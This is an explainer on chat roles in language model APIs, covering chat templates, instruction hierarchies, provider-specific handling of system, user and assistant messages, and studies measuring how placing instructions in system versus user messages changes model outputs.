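# Chat roles in language model APIs: how system, user and assistant messages change outputs, and how to test and report the choice

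## What chat roles are and how they reach the model

A chat role is a label on a message that a program sends to a language model. The label names the party the message comes from, and the common roles are system, developer, user, assistant and tool. Companies that sell access to language models usually do so through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Many of these APIs take a request as a list of messages, each with a role and some content, usually text. In a finished product such as ChatGPT, the company assigns the roles out of the user's view, but programmers and researchers who call the API assign the roles themselves.

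Researchers can easily choose how to assign chat roles without noticing that they have made a choice. For example, a prompt for extracting drug names from medical notes contains an instruction, perhaps a few worked examples, and the note itself. A researcher can put all of it in one user message, put the instruction in a system message and the note in a user message, or present the examples as earlier turns of a conversation. The model's answers may differ between these versions even though the words are the same.

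### The five roles

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists three traditional roles: system, user and assistant. The system message comes first and holds text that the user neither writes nor sees, such as the date or an instruction to correct one of the model's habits. User messages hold what the person types, and assistant messages hold the model's replies.

OpenAI uses five chat roles. In the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) defines a role as the source of a message. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from the programmer who builds an application, user messages from the end user, assistant messages from the model, and tool messages from a program that the model has called. OpenAI (2025) gives an example of the tool role in its guide to harmony, the message format of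 its gpt-oss models. A user asks about the weather in Tokyo, and the model replies with an assistant message that calls a weather function. The application runs the function and puts the result, 20 degrees and sunny, into a tool message. The model can then write its answer.

The word "system" means different things in these two schemes, which can confuse readers comparing older studies with newer ones. In Lambert's scheme, the system message holds the application's instructions. In OpenAI's newer scheme, the developer message holds them, and OpenAI's *Chat*, a reference page for its API, directs programmers to use developer messages instead of system messages with o1 and later models. The "system prompt" of a 2023 paper therefore corresponds roughly to a developer message today, though some services convert one label into the other, or add default text, before the messages reach the model.

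All these definitions describe intended use, but the API does not check that a message's role label is accurate. OpenAI lets developers send assistant messages that the model never wrote, and it describes the user role as partly a catch-all for data. An experimenter can therefore invent a past conversation. Where the API permits it, they can also use a technique called prefill, which ends the message list with the beginning of an assistant message for the model to continue.

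### From a list of messages to one string

A language model takes one sequence of tokens as its input and predicts the next token. Tokens are words or pieces of words, each with a number. A chat template is a rule, usually a few lines of code, that turns the list of messages into this sequence by writing the messages one after another and putting markers around them. The result is called the rendered prompt.

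Lambert's example is a request with two messages. The first has the role system and the content "You are a friendly chatbot who always responds in the style of a ...". The second has the role user and the content "How many helicopters can a human eat in one sitting?" The template turns them into a single string, which runs in this order:

1. a marker that opens a message, the word "system" and a line break;
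2. the sentence about the pirate;
3. a marker that closes the message, and a line break;
4. the opening marker again, the word "user" and a line break;
5. the question about helicopters;
6. the closing marker, and a line break;
7. the opening marker, the word "assistant" and a line break, with nothing after it.

The last item cues the answer. The string ends where an assistant message should start, so the most likely continuation is the text of that message, and the model produces tokens until it produces a closing marker. If the user then asks a second question, the application sends the whole list again with the first answer added as an assistant message, and the template renders a longer string.

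Only the role name, set between markers, identifies a message's role in the sequence. In the harmony format, token 200006 opens a message and token 200007 closes it. The word "assistant" between markers is token 173781, and the digit 2 is token 17. All four belong to one vocabulary and reach the model through the same input. Moving a sentence from the user message to the system message puts it after a different role name and, often, at a different place in the sequence.

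Templates differ from model to model. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the manual for a widely used software library, Mistral-7B-Instruct uses markers for the start and end of a user message, while Zephyr-7B uses one marker for the user and another for the assistant. The manual warns that the wrong markers would make these models perform drastically worse. Templates can also restrict what a researcher may send. The template Lambert prints stops with an error unless user and assistant messages alternate, so it would reject an all-assistant configuration, in which every message has the assistant role.

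### How training gives the markers a meaning

A model that has only been pretrained, meaning trained to predict text from the internet and other sources, has not learned to track whose turn it is in a conversation. Lambert gives the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a deadline in an internet gambling law, because its training has only prepared it to continue documents.

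Fine-tuning on conversations changes this. The developer collects many pairs of requests and good replies, renders them all with the chat template and trains the model further on the result. The objective is still to predict the next token, but with a mask over the prompt, so that only the replies count. The quantity that training reduces is

L = − Σ m(t) · log p( x(t) | x(1), …, x(t−1) ),

where x(t) is the token at position t, p is the probability that the model gives it, and m(t) is 1 for tokens in an assistant message and 0 for all others. In conversations with several turns, some developers count every assistant message and others only the last.

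The mask affects what a role can mean to a model, because fine-tuning of this kind never rewards the model for predicting what a user would write. System and user text matter only as context for predicting the reply. The word "user" after an opening marker gets its meaning from a pattern in the data, where a request tends to follow it and a reply that serves the request tends to come next. Text in the assistant position differs because the model's own output has always appeared there.

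In an exercise that accompanies Lambert's book, the reader fine-tunes OLMo 2, a base model of about one billion parameters, on a set of conversations called No Robots. At first the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers. After a few hundred training steps, it answers the same prompts concisely and then stops.

Besides learning to answer, a model needs to learn which message to follow when two conflict. For example, a developer message might demand riddles while the user asks for plain prose. A company can train the model on conversations that contain such conflicts and reward replies that obey the higher-ranking message. The learned rule is called the instruction hierarchy.

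### The ranking that OpenAI states

OpenAI calls its ranking the chain of command. It announced the current edition of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and judged the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged", so the detailed levels in the 2025 edition are still a fair guide.

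Root rules are the highest of those levels. Only the Spec can contain them, and no message can override them. System messages come next, then developer messages, then user messages. Below these are guidelines, which are defaults in the Spec that context alone can override. Assistant messages, tool messages and quoted text inside any other message have no authority unless a higher instruction grants them some. If two instructions of the same rank conflict, the later one takes precedence.

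The harmony guide gives a slightly different order for the gpt-oss models: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. It agrees with the Spec on the first three roles but ranks assistant messages above tool messages, whereas the Spec gives neither any authority. Under either version, OpenAI's stated policy doesn't require the model to follow an instruction that an experimenter puts in an assistant message. The model may follow it anyway, because the text is part of the context from which it predicts a reply.

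A stated ranking also describes intended behavior, which models may not follow. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. Models sometimes misidentify the role a piece of text belongs to. The Spec covers only OpenAI's models, so a result that depends on its ranking may not hold for another company's models.

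### Chat role and persona

Many papers use "role" to mean a character described in the prompt, such as "you are a doctor" or "you are a strict teacher". This is better called a persona. The helicopter request contains both a persona, the pirate, and a chat role, "system". A researcher can change the chat role alone by moving the pirate sentence to the user message, or the persona alone by replacing the pirate with a lawyer. One experiment from 2023 to 2024 tested 162 personas, under the name "roles", in the system prompts of four model families and found no general gain on factual questions. It did not test the effect of the system label.

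The 2025 Spec used "assistant" for both the chat role and the model as a participant in the conversation. The 2026 edition calls the model "GPT", which makes "assistant" less ambiguous as the name of the role.

### What a study measures

Studies that extract information from text usually score a model by recall and precision. Recall is the share of the true items that the model found, and precision is the share of the items it reported that were true. If a medical note names ten drugs and the model lists eight, six of them correctly, recall is 6/10, or 0.60, and precision is 6/8, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.67 in this example. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a model that lists only one drug, correctly, has perfect precision and a recall of 0.10, but an F1 of only 0.18.

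Such scores depend on the elicitation setup, which is everything the evaluator chooses to draw behaviour from the model: the prompt, the tools, the sampling settings and the number of attempts. The prompt may include few-shot examples, which are solved cases shown before the real one, such as three notes, each with its correct list of drugs. One attempt without examples and the best of five attempts with three examples are different setups for the same model, and we would expect them to give different F1 scores. The role configuration is the full assignment of the prompt's parts to chat roles. For instance, the instruction may go in the developer message, and both the examples and the note in the user message.

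Suppose a team runs the drug task with everything in a user message and gets a recall of 0.60. A second team uses the same model and words but moves the instruction into a developer message, and gets 0.80. This is a placement effect, a change in output that comes from moving the same text to another role. OpenAI's stated policy gives little reason to expect one here. The 2025 Spec treats developer and user messages as interchangeable except when both are present, in which case the developer's have more authority, and an instruction to list drugs does not conflict with a note that mentions them. Training could still produce a placement effect, because it rewards good predictions on the conversations in the training data. If instructions there were mostly in one position, the model may handle them better in that position.

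The first team therefore cannot simply report that the model finds 60% of the drugs, because it measured the model together with a role configuration. The 0.80 figure may be closer to what the model can do, in which case the first prompt led to an underestimate. The gap may instead come from the order of the text, which changed along with the label. Or both figures may be accurate, each for people who use the model in that way.

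## Checking what text the model receives

Software between the API call and the model could explain the gap between the two drug teams. Each team knows which messages it sent, but the software may have added a sentence, joined two messages or changed a label. A study should start by rendering each prompt as the model receives it and reading the result. This takes a few lines of code for an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Researchers using a closed API usually can't see the rendered prompt, though they can learn something about it from documentation and token counts.

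### Printing the prompt of an open-weight model

Hugging Face's *Chat templates* describes how to check the text a model receives. The researcher loads the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and passes the list of messages to its `apply_chat_template` function with `tokenize=False`. The function returns the rendered prompt as text.

Two further settings control how the string ends. With `add_generation_prompt=True`, the template adds the marker that starts an assistant message. Without this marker, the model may continue the user's message. With `continue_final_message=True`, the template leaves the last message open so that the model continues it. The researcher should print the prompt with the same settings as the experiment.

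The printed text can still differ from the tokens that reach the model. Chat templates normally include a start-of-text token, and some tokenizers add another. A researcher who renders the prompt as text and tokenizes it later may therefore send the token twice, which Hugging Face warns can hurt performance. Setting `add_special_tokens=False` when tokenizing the rendered text prevents this. The surest check is to decode the token IDs that go into the model back into text, which will show any duplicate.

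The source of the template also matters. Model files in the GGUF format, which people often use to run models on their own computers, can include a copy of the template. PolarSPARC's *Claude Qwen3 Jinja* has a short script that extracts it from a file for Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 model. Some users replace the template. A community page, *Revised Qwen Chat Templates*, offers one that turns the model's reasoning off by default, whereas the official template turns it on. Two laboratories could send identical messages to the same Qwen model and get different results because only one had reasoning turned on.

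### What a closed API reveals

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers a free service that accepts the same input as a real request and, according to Anthropic's *Token counting*, returns the total number of input tokens. OpenAI reports a similar number with each answer (*Create chat completion*). A researcher can count the tokens in a request, change one thing and count again.

*Examples with system role*, a page in the manual for NVIDIA's model-running software NIM, gives two sample requests to Llama 3.1 8B whose token counts can be subtracted to check for hidden text. The first has a short system message and a question about the 2020 World Series, and comes to 33 tokens. The second adds an assistant message with the answer and a user message with a follow-up question, and comes to 61. The added messages contain 14 words and two punctuation marks. That leaves only about a dozen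 of the 28 extra tokens for role markers and split words, which is too few for a hidden paragraph between the messages.

Subtracting one count from another doesn't reveal text that the provider adds to every request, because that text cancels out. A count also doesn't show wording or order, so it may stay the same when a sentence moves from the start of a prompt to the end. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Token counting* described its counts as estimates and warned that they might include tokens that the company adds automatically. Example counts in documentation can't replace a researcher's own. Anthropic gave the same two examples, 14 tokens without a tool and 403 with one, for Claude Opus 4.8 in May and for Claude Opus 5.5 in December.

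OpenAI's response can also include a "system fingerprint", a code that identifies the configuration of the computers running the model. If the code changes during an experiment, the researcher knows that something behind the API changed, but not whether the change affected the prompt.

### Default text: one request, two prompts

Some templates add a system message when the researcher hasn't sent one. *Handling Custom Chat Templates and Tokenizers*, an AWS guide to Amazon's Bedrock service, includes one such sample template. If the first message isn't a system message, the template starts the prompt with one that reads "You are a helpful assistant." Qwen dropped its default system message with Qwen3, according to Qwen's *Key Concepts*. Both templates put the same markers around each message, so they are easy to compare.

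Suppose a researcher sends one user message, containing an instruction to list drugs and a medical note, to Qwen3 and to a custom model that uses the sample template. The two models receive different prompts:

| Position | Qwen3 | Custom model with the sample template |
|---|---|---|
| First | User message: instruction and note | System message: "You are a helpful assistant." |
| Second | Opening of an assistant message | User message: instruction and note |
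| Third | (nothing) | Opening of an assistant message |

The default sentence also interferes with a test for a placement effect. Moving the instruction into a system message changes Qwen3's prompt as intended. On the custom model, the move also makes the template leave out "You are a helpful assistant.", because the list now starts with a system message. The researcher then can't tell which change affected the score. One remedy is to include the default sentence in a system message in both conditions. Sending an empty system message would remove the sentence, but the template would still print the markers of a system message with nothing between them.

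Defaults can also affect reasoning. *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates*, another community page, reports that the official Qwen 3.8 template sets reasoning effort to "xhigh" by default. *buun Qwen3.6 chat template* says the official Qwen 3.6 template turns reasoning off by putting an empty reasoning block at the start of the reply. This setting therefore changes the prompt, even though it looks separate from it.

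### System messages that move or change label

Claude's API has a separate field for the system prompt, which comes before the list of messages. Anthropic's *Claude Platform* records that on 28 May 2026 the API also began to accept system messages later in the conversation, starting with Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* now lists most of the company's newer models as accepting them, including Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

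A late system message that contains text must follow either a user message or an assistant message that ends with the result of a tool run on Anthropic's servers. It must also be the last message or come just before an assistant message. The API returns an error for any other position, so a researcher can't put a system message between two user messages. When system messages conflict, Anthropic gives the later one precedence.

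A newer option lets a developer mark a late system message as applying to one turn only. Once a later user message follows, the marked message stays in the list, but the API leaves it out of the prompt. Anthropic warns about this for few-shot examples and other invented histories. If a researcher marks a system message this way in an early example, the model never receives its text, even though the text appears in the researcher's request log.

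Official Qwen templates are stricter. The Qwen 3.6 template stops with an error if a system message appears anywhere but first. khazic (2026) reported that the Qwen3.5 template has the same rule and also requires at least one user message. khazic encountered both rules in verl, a library for training models. verl was adding a dummy user message to meet the user-message requirement, which broke the rule about system messages.

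Software that repairs a request without warning is more dangerous than software that returns an error, because the researcher may not notice the change. The *buun* template accepts late system messages and assigns the user role to any message with an unknown role. *Revised Qwen Chat Templates* accepts developer messages, which the official template does not, and relabels them as system messages. A researcher who used this template to compare the developer and system roles would send the same prompt twice and find no placement effect, however sensitive the model was.

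Programmers disagree about which repair does the least harm. vLLM, a widely used program for serving open-weight models, can imitate Anthropic's API. *[Anthropic][Frontend] auto-extract system messages from messages array*, aleksandaryanakiev reported that vLLM rejected requests from Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, because they had a system message in the message list. The proposed fix moved such messages into the separate system field. That proposal was withdrawn, but Syraxius (2026) put forward a similar one. A commenter objected that it would alter the meaning of the request, and suggested changing the role to user and labelling the text as a system command. Either repair would spoil an experiment on placement, because the first changes the message's position and the second changes its role.

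### Messages that merge or disappear

Claude's API combines consecutive user messages into one, and does the same with consecutive assistant messages, according to Anthropic's *Create a Message*. If a researcher tested on Claude whether three worked examples help more in three consecutive user messages than in one, the API would join the three messages before the model received them, and the two prompts would be nearly identical. Anthropic also treats consecutive system messages placed later in a conversation as a single system section.

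According to NVIDIA's manual for NIM, a request can include several system messages, and the model processes them in order. Other combinations of software and template may drop a system message. In *Qwen 3 VL System Prompt*, a discussion on vLLM's forum, a user of the image-reading model Qwen3-VL concluded that the default template had been dropping a system prompt.

Text can also disappear from the history. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an application can send that reasoning back with the next request. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* describes how Qwen3's template removes earlier reasoning that it treats as no longer needed. With Claude, whether earlier reasoning is kept depends on the model and the account. In an example from Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a conversation moves from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5.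 Opus can't read Fable's reasoning, so the API drops it without returning an error.

Some replications are harder than they look because reasoning from Fable 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 works only in the account that produced it or a linked one. If one laboratory publishes its stored conversations and another replays them from an unlinked account, the second laboratory's model doesn't receive the earlier reasoning. The API can list what it dropped, but the researcher has to turn that feature on.

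### Tool definitions in the system prompt

Offering Claude a tool also changes its system prompt. In 2025, Anthropic's *Choosing a model* explained that the company builds a special system prompt from the tool definitions, the tool settings and any system prompt the developer has written. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's *Tool use (function calling)* reported that the added instructions, excluding the tool definitions, took 346 tokens when the model could decide whether to use a tool and 313 when the request forced it to use one.

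If an experiment gives a tool to only one group of prompts, that group also receives hundreds of tokens of system text that the researcher did not write. Companies also differ in the role they use for a tool's result. OpenAI has a tool role for it, while Claude's API expects it inside a user message.

### When the last message is from the assistant

If a message list ends with an assistant message, the model might be meant to continue that message (a prefill) or to treat it as finished and write another. Software handles this in several ways, often without any notice to the researcher.

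Hugging Face's text-generation pipeline, which renders the prompt and runs the model in one step, treats a final assistant message as a prefill unless the researcher changes a setting. The sample template from AWS instead closes every message and, if a generation prompt is requested, opens a new assistant message, so the researcher's last message becomes part of the conversation history. The template also accepts a conversation made up only of assistant messages, but it puts its default system message first, so the model receives a system message that the researcher didn't send.

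Older Claude models continue a prefilled assistant message. In an example from Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the user message asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the Latin for "ant" and offers three options, and the assistant message reads "The answer is (". With a limit of one output token, the model answers "C". Anthropic's *Claude API errors* states that Claude 4.6 and later instead return an error saying that the conversation must end with a user message, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* confirms this for the company's latest models. An all-assistant configuration therefore fails on all of these newer models.

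Researchers are running out of Claude models on which they can repeat older prefill experiments. Anthropic plans to retire Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026 and Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027.

Some libraries change the messages before sending them so that callers don't run into the new rule. Agno, a library for building agents, adds a user message after the final assistant message when the model doesn't support prefill (Agno, *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM*, 2026). ProAndMax offers a wrapper that turns the assistant message into a system instruction about how to start the reply (*Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*). Depending on the library, the same list of messages can reach Claude as history followed by a user message the library added, or as a longer system prompt with no assistant message.

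On open-weight reasoning models, prefill can also stop the model from using its reasoning block before it answers. Hugging Face warns that text placed in the ordinary content of the final message closes that block before the model starts to write. If a researcher compares prompts with and without prefill, only the answers without prefill can follow reasoning in that block, unless the researcher prefills the separate reasoning field.

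### Rules by provider

The table collects these rules for six models and tools. A dash marks a point that a researcher would need to test.

| Model or software | Roles accepted | Default text | Unusual sequences | Date checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API | User and assistant; system in a separate field and, on most newer models, later in the list | Tool instructions, if the request includes tools | Joins consecutive messages with the same role; rejects misplaced system messages; rejects a final assistant message from Claude 4.6 on | 24 November to 5 December 2026 |
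| Qwen3.5 and Qwen 3.6, official templates | System, user and assistant; not developer | No default system message | Error if a system message is not first; Qwen3.5 also needs a user message | December 2026, mostly from users' reports |
| Amazon Nova | User and assistant; system in a separate field | — | — | December 2026 |
| NVIDIA NIM 1.3.0 | System, user and assistant | No default system message | Processes several system messages in order | December 2026; the samples date from 2024 |
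| Hugging Face text-generation pipeline | Depends on the model's template | Depends on the model's template | Continues a final assistant message | December 2026 |
| Sample template for custom models on Bedrock | Any label | "You are a helpful assistant." if the first message is not a system message | Prints messages in the order given; treats a final assistant message as history | December 2026 |

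AWS's *Using the system role* says that Nova's system prompt overrides instructions in user messages and applies to every turn. This describes how the model should behave but doesn't show how the service arranges the text the model receives.

The dates matter because providers change these rules. In September 2025, Anthropic did not allow a system role in the message list and still documented prefill as a standard technique. A researcher who repeats a study from that month on a current Claude model may have to change the role configuration before the API will accept the request.

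## Placing the instructions: system message or user message

After checking how an API renders each message, a researcher still has to decide which message should hold the instruction. In the drug task, the instruction could go in a system message or in the user message with the note. If it comes first in both versions and the software adds no default text, the two prompts differ only in their role markers.

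### The usual advice

Most advice places each part of a prompt according to how often it changes. Mistral's *Prompting* describes the system prompt as general context and instructions, typically managed by a developer, and says the user prompt is provided during the conversation. hamel.dev's *What should go in the system prompt vs. the user prompt?* (2025) recommends putting standing rules and the output format in the system prompt, and the task, examples and data in the user prompt. In 2025, Anthropic recommended using the system prompt only to give Claude a persona and putting everything else, including task instructions, in the user turn.

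The drug instruction is a standing rule, because it stays the same for every note, but it is also the task itself. Under hamel.dev's guidelines, it could go in either the system message or the user message, whereas Anthropic's guidelines favoured the user message.

One reason to use the system prompt, unrelated to answer quality, is prompt caching. Providers can store the processed beginning of a prompt and reuse it in later requests. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* explains that the system prompt suits caching because it comes first and rarely changes.

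Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues (2025), in *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells*, treat a missing system message as a fault. A code smell is a programming habit that causes no immediate error but makes software worse, and "No System Message" is one of five in their catalogue. They advise programmers to always include a system message that defines roles, goals and constraints, and to keep task details in the user message. Their detection program found the fault in 69 of 200 open-source projects. When they checked 21 of its detections by hand, 18 were correct.

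These figures measure how common the habit is, but not whether it makes a model's answers worse. Mahmoudi and colleagues based the advice on earlier publications, company documentation, a blog post and a question on a programmers' forum, and they left measuring the effects to future work. Their example also adds new instructions and a system message at the same time. The faulty version asks for an explanation of recursion, and the corrected version adds a system message that reads "You are a Computer Science tutor. Answer clearly." If the second answer is better, the extra words may be the reason, and they might work just as well in the user message.

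Other research gives the advice mixed support. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a literature review, describes many reports that system-level instructions improve performance, but also studies that found no measurable effect. To test the placement itself, an experiment must move the same text from one message to the other.

### Following long lists of rules

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, ran such an experiment with five models. Each prompt asked for a short essay that obeyed 10, 20, 40, 80, 120 or 160 rules. Five rules appeared in every prompt. They set a range for the word count, the number of paragraphs, the first word and the closing sentence, and banned exclamation marks. The remaining rules required or banned particular words. A program checked every rule, so the scores did not depend on anyone's judgement.

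Half the prompts had the block of rules in the system prompt. The other half had an empty system prompt and a user message with the rules followed by the essay task, so the rules came before the task in both cases. Eliav also wrote the rules in four formats (markdown, plain text, prose and a table) and ran each combination 20 times, which gave 960 essays per model.

Depending on the model, 59% to 94% of essays met every rule when there were 10 rules, but almost none did when there were 80. Eliav therefore compared the two placements at 160 rules by the share of individual rules that the essays met. The table shows how this share changed when the rules moved from the system prompt to the user message. For comparison, the last column shows the change from switching the rules from plain text to markdown.

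| Model | Essays that obeyed all 10 rules | Moving 160 rules to the user message | Writing 160 rules in markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | +6.6 points | +2.1 points |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | +5.1 points | −4.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | No clear difference | +1.2 points |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | −1.8 points | −0.7 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | −8.7 points | −0.8 points |

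In a list of 160 rules, Haiku's gain equals about 11 rules per essay and Gemini's loss about 14. One of the two Qwen models gained and the other lost, so a result for one model may not hold for another, even in the same family.

Eliav calculated a 95% Wilson interval, a standard uncertainty range for a proportion, for each share. The intervals for the two placements overlapped only for Sonnet 5, but they probably understate the uncertainty. Each placement had only 80 essays per model at 160 rules, and intervals based on 80 results would normally be too wide to separate shares that differ by 1.8 points. Eliav seems to have counted every rule in every essay as a separate result, which gives 12,800 results. These aren't independent, because one essay that stops early can break dozens of rules. If each essay counted as one result, the intervals for Qwen 27B, where the difference was small, might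 also overlap.

Some of Gemini's responses to rules in prose or table format contained no essay, only a fragment that looked like the model's internal reasoning about the rules. Eliav scored these as failures. If they were more common with one placement, they account for part of Gemini's 8.7-point difference.

The experiment is also relevant to the advice to always include a system message. When the rules were in the user message, the system prompt was empty, which is close to the fault in the catalogue. Yet Haiku and Qwen 35B followed more rules this way than when the rules were in the system message. The experiment does not show whether adding a short, general system message would have helped while the rules stayed in the user message.

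Few prompts contain 160 rules, and the effect may be different in shorter ones. Eliav fitted a curve to each model's results to estimate how many rules a prompt can have before compliance starts to fall quickly. For Gemini, the estimate was about 82 rules with system placement and 46 with user placement, so the disadvantage of user placement probably begins well before 160. For Haiku, the estimates were similar, at 98 and 104. A typical extraction prompt has five or ten instructions, far fewer than any of these estimates.

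### Describing groups of people

Where information about the user appears may also affect the tone of an answer. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Position is Power* with six commercial models, one smaller and one larger from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They chose 50 descriptions of people, such as "socialist", "Christian" and "union leader", covering ethnicity, politics, religion, union membership, health, and sex and sexuality.

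Each prompt identified the user as a member of one group and asked for 200 words about a group. The researchers repeated this for every combination of 50 users and 50 described groups, producing 2,500 descriptions per model for each placement. They used a separate language model, trained to classify sentiment, to score how negative each description was.

Their measure of bias is the range of these scores. Let s(i, j) be the negative-sentiment score when the model describes group j to a user from group i. The bias for group j is

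B(j) = max s(i, j) − min s(i, j),

where the maximum and minimum are over all 50 kinds of user. Suppose that a model's description of centrists scores 0.70 when the user is a socialist, 0.10 when the user is a centrist, and something in between for everyone else. The bias for centrists is then 0.60. Neumann and colleagues averaged B(j) over the 50 described groups, once for each placement, and subtracted the user-prompt average from the system-prompt average. A positive difference means that descriptions varied more with the user's identity when the system prompt contained it.

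| Company | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini: −0.003 | GPT-4o: +0.127 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B: +0.062 | Gemini 1.5 Pro: +0.197 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku: +0.227 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: +0.335 |

The sentiment score runs from 0 to 1, so a difference of 0.335 is large. The difference was positive for every model except GPT-4o mini, where it was almost zero, and each company's larger model had the larger difference.

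For example, when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo". When it identified the user as a nationalist, the model wrote that centrists "lack the courage and conviction" to stand up for the nation. When the same identities were in the user message, the model gave both users a neutral description of centrists as people who take ideas from the left and the right.

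The researchers also hinted at the user's identity through likes, habits and values. The differences between placements were smaller for the Claude and Gemini models: 0.109 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.166 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, −0.041 for Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B and 0.042 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

These results don't isolate the effect of the role, because the wording changed with it. The user message contained only "I am" followed by the identity. The system prompt stated the user's identity and added an instruction to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". A model that follows this instruction should slant its answers towards the user, wherever the instruction appears. The system prompt also included "You are a helpful assistant." only when the identity was in the user message.

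A fairer comparison would put the full instruction in the user message as well. Otherwise, the large differences could come mostly from the extra sentence in the system message. Some models, particularly Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, also sometimes treated the system message's description of the user as a persona to adopt. For example, they wrote as someone living with a chronic illness.

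The range depends on the two most extreme of 50 scores, so one unusual description can change it a lot. It also doesn't show whether descriptions became more negative overall, because it grows if either the highest score rises or the lowest one falls.

Mahmoudi and colleagues cite this study among their sources for the "No System Message" fault. But every prompt in the study had a system message, so it can't show what happens when a programmer leaves one out. If anything, its results are a reason for caution about using system messages.

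### Ranking people for scarce resources

In a second experiment, Neumann and colleagues tested whether the same information would change decisions. They wrote 40 scenarios about allocating resources, five in each of eight areas such as healthcare, disaster response and financial services. Each scenario had four cases for the model to rank by priority. The user's identity had no bearing on who should come first.

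The researchers compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which measures how far two rankings agree. It takes every pair of cases and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order. If C pairs are in the same order, D pairs are in opposite orders, and T₁ and T₂ correct for ties in each ranking, then

τ = (C − D) / √[(C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂)].

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. Four cases make six pairs, so swapping two neighbouring cases reverses one pair and leaves the other five unchanged. Tau is then (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

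This difference appears in one of the published examples, in which Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked four candidates for an organ transplant. The order was A, B, C, D when the user message identified the user as Black, and A, C, B, D when the system prompt did. In the second case, the model also justified its ranking in an imitated dialect. The instruction to stay true to the user's identity could explain the dialect, and perhaps the ranking.

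Across all scenarios, Neumann and colleagues compared each placement with a baseline that did not mention an identity. For all but one of the six models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rankings moved further from the baseline when the system prompt stated the identity than when the user message did. But when the prompt only hinted at the identity, user placement moved the larger models' rankings further. The researchers described the deviations from the baseline as similar in size for both placements.

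They also compared the two placements directly and found that the rankings differed. The direct comparison is needed because two rankings can be equally far from the baseline and still disagree about who comes first. But some disagreement can appear even between runs of the same prompt. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) had an open-weight model choose the most probable token at every step, and a few answers still changed from one run to the next. Comparing repeated runs of the same prompt would show how much of the difference in rankings is noise.

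### An early result: labelling table columns

An older experiment gives some support to the idea that message roles improve accuracy. In *Column Type Annotation using ChatGPT*, Korini and Bizer (2023) asked gpt-3.5-turbo to label 250 columns of data from websites, using 32 possible labels. For example, a column containing "7:30 AM" and "10:00 AM" should be labeled "time".

The study compared three ways of presenting the data: a single column described as a column, the same values described as text, and the whole table with a request for all its labels at once. It first tested each version as one block of text with step-by-step instructions, then with the task and instructions in system messages and the data in a user message. The scores are F1, calculated over all columns together.

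| Presentation | Without message roles | With message roles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column | 62.27 | 78.61 | +16.34 |
| Text | 57.95 | 74.15 | +16.20 |
| Table | 80.16 | 85.25 | +5.09 |

Korini and Bizer concluded that message roles helped in every case, but in their printed prompts the wording and layout changed along with the roles. The version without roles begins by telling the model to answer "I don't know" if the information is insufficient, and ends with a cue such as "Class:" for the model to complete. The role templates have neither. They also divide the task and instructions into two system messages and rephrase the request.

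Removing the "I don't know" option could raise F1 by itself, because a guess is sometimes right and "I don't know" never counts as a correct label. Removing the final cue could also change the form of the answer and how easily the researchers' program can match it to a label.

The gains therefore come from the redesigned prompt as a whole. A team that copied it might well have got better labels from gpt-3.5-turbo in 2023, but the experiment can't show that the system role caused the improvement. It also used only that one model, which is now more than three years old.

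### Agents, speech and misleading advice

In *SCOPE*, Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025) compared where to place instructions for a system of AI agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. Their method writes short guidelines from the agents' mistakes and successes and adds them to the prompts as the agents work. They tested it on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that require web research and other tool use.

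The agents solved 46.06% of the tasks with the guidelines in the system prompt and 41.21% with the guidelines in the user prompt. But they made fewer errors with the guidelines in the user prompt, 1,000 compared with 1,461, and ran out of steps less often. Pei and colleagues suggest that the agents followed guidelines in the user prompt too strictly and stopped exploring too early. A team that cared more about avoiding errors than finishing tasks would choose the user prompt.

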